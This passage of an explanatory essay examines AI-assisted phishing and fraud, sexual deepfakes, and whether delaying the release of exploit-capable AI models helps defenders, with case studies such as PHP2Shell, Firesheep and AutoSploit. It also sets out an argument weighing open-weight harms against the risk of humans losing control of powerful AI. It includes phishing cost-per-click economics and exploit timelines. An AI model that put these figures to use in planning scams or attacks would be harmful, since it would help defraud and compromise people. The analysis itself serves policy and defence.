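With about 25 people in each group, the true rate for AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 70%. The comparison also favored the AI, which wrote a separate email for each person using details it had found online, whereas the experts sent everyone in their group the same email about student research jobs. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, published in a journal in June 2026, reports the same experiment with the same 101 participants, so it adds no evidence about newer models.

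A much larger experiment had a different result. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. About 4% clicked on generic emails, whether a person or an AI had written them. The rate was 10% for personalised emails written by AI and 24% for those written by a human researcher. The team used small AI models that it ran on its own hardware, so a better model might have come closer to the human's rate.

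Czybik and colleagues probably overstate the effect of AI personalisation when they say it almost tripled the click rate. They could personalise emails only for employees with public information online, and most of the generic emails went to employees without any. About 600 employees with public information did get generic emails, and their click rate was roughly 7% for emails written by AI and 5% for those written by a human. Compared with these rates, personalisation raised clicks by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.

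### Why a cheaper email can matter even if it is no better

In the 2024 result, AI did no better than existing experts, which is only partly reassuring because experts are slow. In 34 hours, a person could write 60 personal emails and, at a click rate of 54%, get about 32 clicks. The AI could write the same 60 for $2.40 and then write another 6,000.

AI can be worth using even when it does clearly worse than a person. The human researcher in the German experiment spent seven minutes on each email. At $5.47 an hour, the figure Heiding and colleagues used for a Russian wage, each email would cost about 64 cents and each click $2.64. The AI's emails cost three cents each, or 30 cents per click. The researcher wrote much better emails, but each click would cost almost nine times as much.

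Neither experiment tracked what happened after people clicked. To estimate profits, Heiding and colleagues assumed that between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a successful scam, and that each successful scam brings in $136. They took the percentages from ordinary online marketing because they found no credible figure for crime. At their middle value of 2.35%, an AI email brings in about $1.72 on average and costs five cents, including a cent for the sender's address. If only one click in 10,000 led to a payment, the email would bring in less than a cent and, by the same break-even calculation that applies to exploit kits, would lose money.

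Sending more emails may also not produce more victims if the scammers can empty only a few accounts, like Herley's gang with its ten money mules. But they could choose the richest victims, so losses might rise while the number of victims stayed the same.

Spam filters may be another limit, but the evidence is mixed. Czybik and colleagues had the university exempt their emails from its filter, so their click rates don't account for emails it would have blocked. When they tested the filter separately, it flagged only one of 3,949 emails. But they noted that it could have caught the emails by their reused sender names. A criminal who sends more emails has to keep finding new names and addresses or risk making the campaign easier to recognise.

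AI can also help filter out phishing emails. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, the true rate of false alarms could have been as high as 15%, which would be too high for office use.

### Have losses risen?

Fraud losses have risen, but it is unclear how much of the rise is due to AI. The FBI first reported on AI separately in its figures for 2025. According to PPC Land, 22,364 of about a million complaints (about 2%) mentioned AI, and these accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in losses (about 4%).

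Total losses rose by 26%, or about $4.3 billion. Even if AI caused all of the AI-related losses, they would explain only about a fifth of that increase. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low. Victims often can't tell whether AI wrote the message that fooled them. But some complaints may mention AI only because the scam involved a fake investment in it, and some of the criminals who used AI would have succeeded without it.

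Payment fraud in the UK cost £659.5 million in the first half of 2026, 8% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). The number of cases fell from 2.07 million to 1.78 million, as BriefTea's *UK fraud losses reach £659.5m in six months, up 8%* reports, so the average loss per case rose from about £295 to £370. Losses grew fastest, by 22%, in scams that persuade victims to send the money themselves. This is consistent with AI making scammers more persuasive, but the figures do not separate scams that used AI from those that did not.

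### Where the harm happens

A sexual fake of a real person harms the victim as soon as somebody posts it, whereas a scammer still has to get an email past spam filters and find a money mule. If software leads people to target ten times as many victims with fakes, the harm therefore rises roughly tenfold. It rises less if they make ten times as many images of the same victims, since the hundredth image of someone probably adds less harm than the first. A tenfold increase in scam emails may add almost no harm if the gang sending them was already taking money from as many victims as it could handle.

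The IWF worries about a crime that combines the two, in which extortion gangs threaten children with faked images. The gangs still have to collect the money, but the child may be badly hurt even if nobody pays.

This difference also gives defenders more chances to stop a scam than a fake image. British banks stopped £810.5 million of unauthorised fraud in the first half of 2026, more than criminals stole through all types of payment fraud. A fake image is much harder to stop once it is public. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, and even after X removed a post, the image stayed online at its direct address. In an earlier test that Fontana and colleagues describe, researchers reported sexual images to X as non-consensual, and X removed none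 of them in three weeks. When they reported images for breach of copyright instead, X removed them quickly.

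## What a delay before release gives defenders

British banks can stop a scam because there is a delay between the victim's mistake and the criminal getting the money. Defenders can also use a delay before an attack tool is released, if its developer allows one. Developers often justify not waiting by saying that somebody else will soon release the same thing. This is the "already available" argument applied to the future, and like a moving baseline, it allows every developer to justify a release by pointing to the next developer.

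If a rival will release an equally good tool in four weeks, holding back gives defenders at most four more weeks, but that time may be worth having. Suppose the tool attacks a flaw that already has a fix, and each week owners patch 5% of the systems still exposed. In four weeks they will patch 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, of the exposed systems, which will stay patched after the rival's release.

If nobody can fix anything during a delay, the delay mainly postpones the harm. Criminals who would have robbed 1,000 firms in March rob them in April instead. A delay is more useful when the harm would end on a fixed date anyway, for example if owners will retire the software at the end of the year.

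A steady patching rate of 5% a week is probably optimistic, because careful owners patch first and some owners never do. The table compares it with a case in which half of the owners patch at 10% a week and the other half never patch, so both cases start at the same overall rate.

| Length of delay | Targets removed if all owners patch at 5% a week | Targets removed if half never patch |
|---|---|---|
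| 2 weeks | 10% | 10% |
| 4 weeks | 19% | 17% |
| 17 weeks (about four months) | 58% | 42% |
| 30 weeks (about seven months) | 79% | 48% |

If many owners never patch, a long delay helps defenders much less, though the first few weeks help about as much as they otherwise would. Reducing the number of vulnerable systems may also not reduce the number of attacks, because a gang that can handle only 40 victims will still find 40 among the systems that remain.

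### How far behind open models are

The UK's AI Security Institute has measured how long leading open-weight AI models take to catch up with the best closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gave the second result less weight because it had fewer such networks to test on. The networks also had no staff or software defending them.

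CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a US government evaluation, also found the model's cyber skills comparable to those of Opus 4.6. Epoch AI estimates that the lag in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026.

A lag measured this way describes the past, and AISI warned that the lag did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump Mythos Preview made in April. In July that seemed some way off, as GLM-5.2 scored 21% on CAISI's test of exploit-writing and Mythos Preview scored 57%. But GLM-5.3, released in August, nearly matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests on Chrome, so the lag for that skill was only about four months.

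A capability may also become much cheaper to use when it reaches an open model. For tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated from the developers' list prices that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released five months later, cost 28 cents. Waiting can therefore be worth more than the short delay suggests, even if somebody else will release the capability soon, because the later release may bring in attackers who could not have afforded the earlier one.

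### What defenders did with the time

From April, Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could search their own software for flaws before attackers had anything comparable. By 22 May, roughly 50 partners had found thousands of flaws, according to *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched*.

Finding flaws turned out to be faster than fixing them. Suppose the partners find 10,000 flaws and the people responsible can fix 300 a week. If a comparable open model is released after 17 weeks, they will have fixed 5,100, and attackers could still use the other 4,900. Anyone who stole the list could exploit those flaws without a model. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of what a head start achieved, and the number of systems with the fix installed would be a better one.

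Installing fixes takes time. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that technical staff often have to test a patch in case it crashes something, and that many patches require them to take a system offline. In Anthropic's tests on patched Windows flaws, Mythos Preview produced its first proof of concept in 31 minutes and its slowest exploit in less than six hours, faster than most companies can test and install a patch.

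Z.ai gave defenders much less time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. During those weeks, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments while the company tested and strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

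Two weeks is enough time to install many existing patches, but very little time to deal with a newly found flaw. In Anthropic's study, Mozilla's finished fixes typically took 19 days to reach Firefox users. At that pace, a fix that was ready on the first day of Z.ai's hold would probably not have reached users by the last day.

The time Z.ai spent on safeguards probably achieved less than the time its partners spent fixing flaws. Axios reports that the company acknowledged it could not control how people used or modified the model after release. But a patch protects its owner whichever model an attacker uses.

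### A delay that helps attackers

While a finished fix waits to ship, as at Mozilla, the delay helps attackers instead. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, its report of 29 October found that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim.

An exploit of this kind stops working against anyone who installs the next update, which would limit a criminal who needs months to find victims. But success against six releases suggests that an attacker could replace each exploit as it expired, and $1,000 is a third of the median price Allodi found for a single exploit on the Russian market.

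Mozilla could respond by shipping fixes sooner or by publishing its source code later. Shipping sooner would leave less time to catch a faulty update. Publishing later would make it harder for outside volunteers to check the work, and would not stop attackers from comparing the old and new versions once the update was out.

### PHP2Shell

The PHP flaws of October 2026, together called PHP2Shell, are the best recent example of a planned delay. Researchers noticed several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they did not seem exploitable, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026). In August 2026 the security company Calif found a way to use two flaws to take over web servers. Calif had access to OpenAI's restricted security models through a programme for open-source projects, according to *How the security community found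 the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026).

PHP runs on about 70% of websites, and the people who knew about the flaws spent the next weeks quietly getting patches to the largest web hosts. They planned to publish the patches on 21 October. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that details leaked a day early. According to The Hacker News, the patches still came out around the scheduled time, and full disclosure had been due on 22 October. Defenders therefore lost a day or two of secrecy at the end of a delay of at least seven weeks.

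Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, three days before the leak, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Whittaker thinks those attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out.

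Few of these attempts seem to have succeeded. GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks by 29 October, according to Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026). The worst known case was a suspected Chinese campaign that used an AI-assisted exploit to take full control of 25 servers, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). Dream, the security company that uncovered the campaign, told Greig that even in that campaign PHP2Shell alone only let the attacker run commands on a firewall, and that controlling it completely required a second flaw.

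The big hosts had their patches on 21 October, but many other sites went offline as a precaution. InfoQ reports that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the update, and how to tell whether it had installed. Many servers were running outdated versions, and a longer embargo would probably have done little for their owners, who had not been keeping up with ordinary updates.

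Whittaker had expected a wave of mass hacks and credits the private patching with preventing one. The patching probably helped, since a patched host protects every site it runs. But Whittaker also notes that the flaws were hard to exploit, which would have limited the attacks even without an embargo. Six weeks later, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the response had been an overreaction. One way to find out is to compare break-ins at hosts that had the patch early with those at similar hosts that did not.

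Attackers now move quickly whether or not anything leaks. WordPress patched a critical flaw in its own software in July, and Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) reports that the first probing came that same evening. The seven weeks before the PHP patches were therefore worth far more to defenders than the day they lost.

An embargo also carries a risk, because owners who do not know about a flaw cannot protect themselves from an attacker who finds it independently. If attackers have a 2% chance each week of finding the flaw, the chance that they find it during a ten-week embargo is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. At 10% a week, it is about 65%. As AI makes flaws easier to find, long embargoes get riskier, although AI may also help maintainers prepare the fix faster.

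### Releasing a tool to force a fix

Butler released Firesheep in 2010 without a delay. Websites had known about sidejacking for years and had not acted, so telling them privately and waiting would have been pointless. The weekly patching rate was close to zero, and Butler meant the release to raise it.

Firesheep's release seems to have prompted sites to offer more encryption. Three months later, in January 2011, Facebook let users choose to encrypt their whole sessions, and Twitter added a similar setting that March. But these settings protected only the users who turned them on, and Facebook did not encrypt everyone's sessions by default until 2013.

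The fix would probably have come anyway, though later. Google had made encryption the default for Gmail in January 2010, nine months before Firesheep, and Facebook said at the time of the release that it was already testing full encryption. The rest of the web took much longer to switch, and Firesheep contributed little to that change. Encrypted pages became the majority only around the start of 2017, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance in 2013 and after the non-profit service Let's Encrypt began giving away the necessary certificates in 2015.

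Whether an earlier fix is worth the extra attacks depends on how long the fix would otherwise have taken. Suppose strangers hijack 1,000 accounts a month, and a release raises this to 10,000 a month until the website encrypts its pages three months later, for a total of 30,000. Without the release, there would have been 24,000 hijackings if the fix took two years and 48,000 if it took four. With these invented figures, the release reduces harm only if the website would otherwise have taken more than 30 months to encrypt its pages. Butler could point to at least six years of inaction since the first papers, while a critic could point to Gmail.

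The same defence is much weaker for AutoSploit, a free program that someone using the name Vector published at the end of January 2018. It connected Shodan, a search engine for devices on the internet, to the exploits in Metasploit, so one person could easily attack a long list of strangers' machines. Shodan and Metasploit were already public and popular. Vector argued that responsibility lay with whoever used the program. Bejtlich saw no legitimate reason to put mass exploitation within reach of unskilled attackers, and predicted that it would end badly.

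Firesheep embarrassed a few large companies, each of which could protect millions of users at once. AutoSploit exposed the owners of neglected machines all over the world, many of whom would never hear of it. The software makers had often issued patches long before, so there was no one to pressure into a fix that would reach everyone. The security researcher Jerry Gamblin quickly published code to block Shodan's scanners from a network, but only an attentive owner would have installed it, and it did not repair the flaws.

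Bejtlich's prediction does not seem to have come true either, as no major wave of attacks was clearly traced to AutoSploit. This may be because the tool fired old exploits at machines with little regard for whether they would work. Criminals who knew how to choose their targets could already do better, and those who did not may have had little success. An AI agent that checks each target and learns from its failures, as in the PaperCut campaign, would largely remove that limit.

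### When publishing helps defenders more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who study AI governance, offer a way to compare such cases. They ask whether publishing a piece of knowledge helps people who want to cause harm more than it helps people trying to prevent it.

How much a release helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The "already available" argument covers only the first of these. How much a release helps defenders also depends on whether enough people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

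Shevlane and Dafoe think that publishing software flaws often favours defence, because a vendor can write a patch and send it to everyone. They warn AI researchers not to assume the same of their own work. Many harmful uses of AI exploit people or institutions instead of faulty code, and no patch can stop the public from being fooled by a realistic fake. Even when a solution exists, it may spread slowly, as when a country has to replace equipment or manufacture a vaccine.

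These factors help explain why Firesheep and AutoSploit deserve different judgements, even though both packaged public methods for beginners. Sidejacking, the attack Firesheep automated, had a good fix that a few companies could deploy. Fixes also existed for the flaws AutoSploit exploited, but they had already failed to reach the machines it attacked. PHP2Shell was somewhere in between, because web hosts could protect many sites at once but many individual site owners were hard to reach.

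The framework does not specify how to weigh the factors, so two people can agree on all of them and still disagree about a release. It is also harder to apply to a general AI model such as GLM-5.3, which can help write a patch for one program and an exploit for another, than to a single flaw. Timing can also change the result. Attackers could use an exploit for PHP within hours, while owners needed days or weeks to install the patch. Telling the hosts first therefore helped defenders, without changing what everybody eventually learned.

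### Accepting a cost in lives

Lambert expected fairly modest harm from an open Mythos, but some people accept that an open-weight release would kill people and still think it could be worthwhile. They mainly fear that humans will later lose control of much more powerful AI. They think open models reduce that danger because independent researchers can examine and retrain them, and because the public sees sooner what AI can do.

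Suppose a model could help amateurs make biological weapons, and publishing its weights would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people by a third of a percentage point. This would cause an expected 100,000 deaths a year, or 300,000 over three years. A loss of control over AI could kill all eight billion people, so the release would still save lives on balance if it reduced the chance of that by more than about one in 27,000.

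The small threshold makes the argument look strong, but it is also the main problem, because nobody can measure a change of one in 27,000 or be sure of its direction. Open weights also help outsiders build more capable AI, which could make a loss of control more likely. If that effect were slightly larger than the benefit to safety research, the release would cause deaths now and more deaths later. The people who died in the meantime would not have agreed to the trade, and a company that made it alone would be imposing it on them.

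Even supporters do not extend the argument to models that could design new biological weapons or greatly speed up AI research, where they expect the harm to exceed the benefit. The argument is also weaker if companies give independent researchers deep access to closed models, because much of the safety research can then happen without a release.

Delaying release can improve the trade even for someone who already accepts it. If DNA suppliers had to screen every order, including those from buyers without federal money, a model's advice on making a virus would be less useful to an amateur. If waiting a year for such a rule halved the expected deaths from 100,000 a year to 50,000, then 50,000 fewer people would die in each later year of the model's use. The safety research would start a year later, and how much that matters depends on how soon the more powerful AI arrives.
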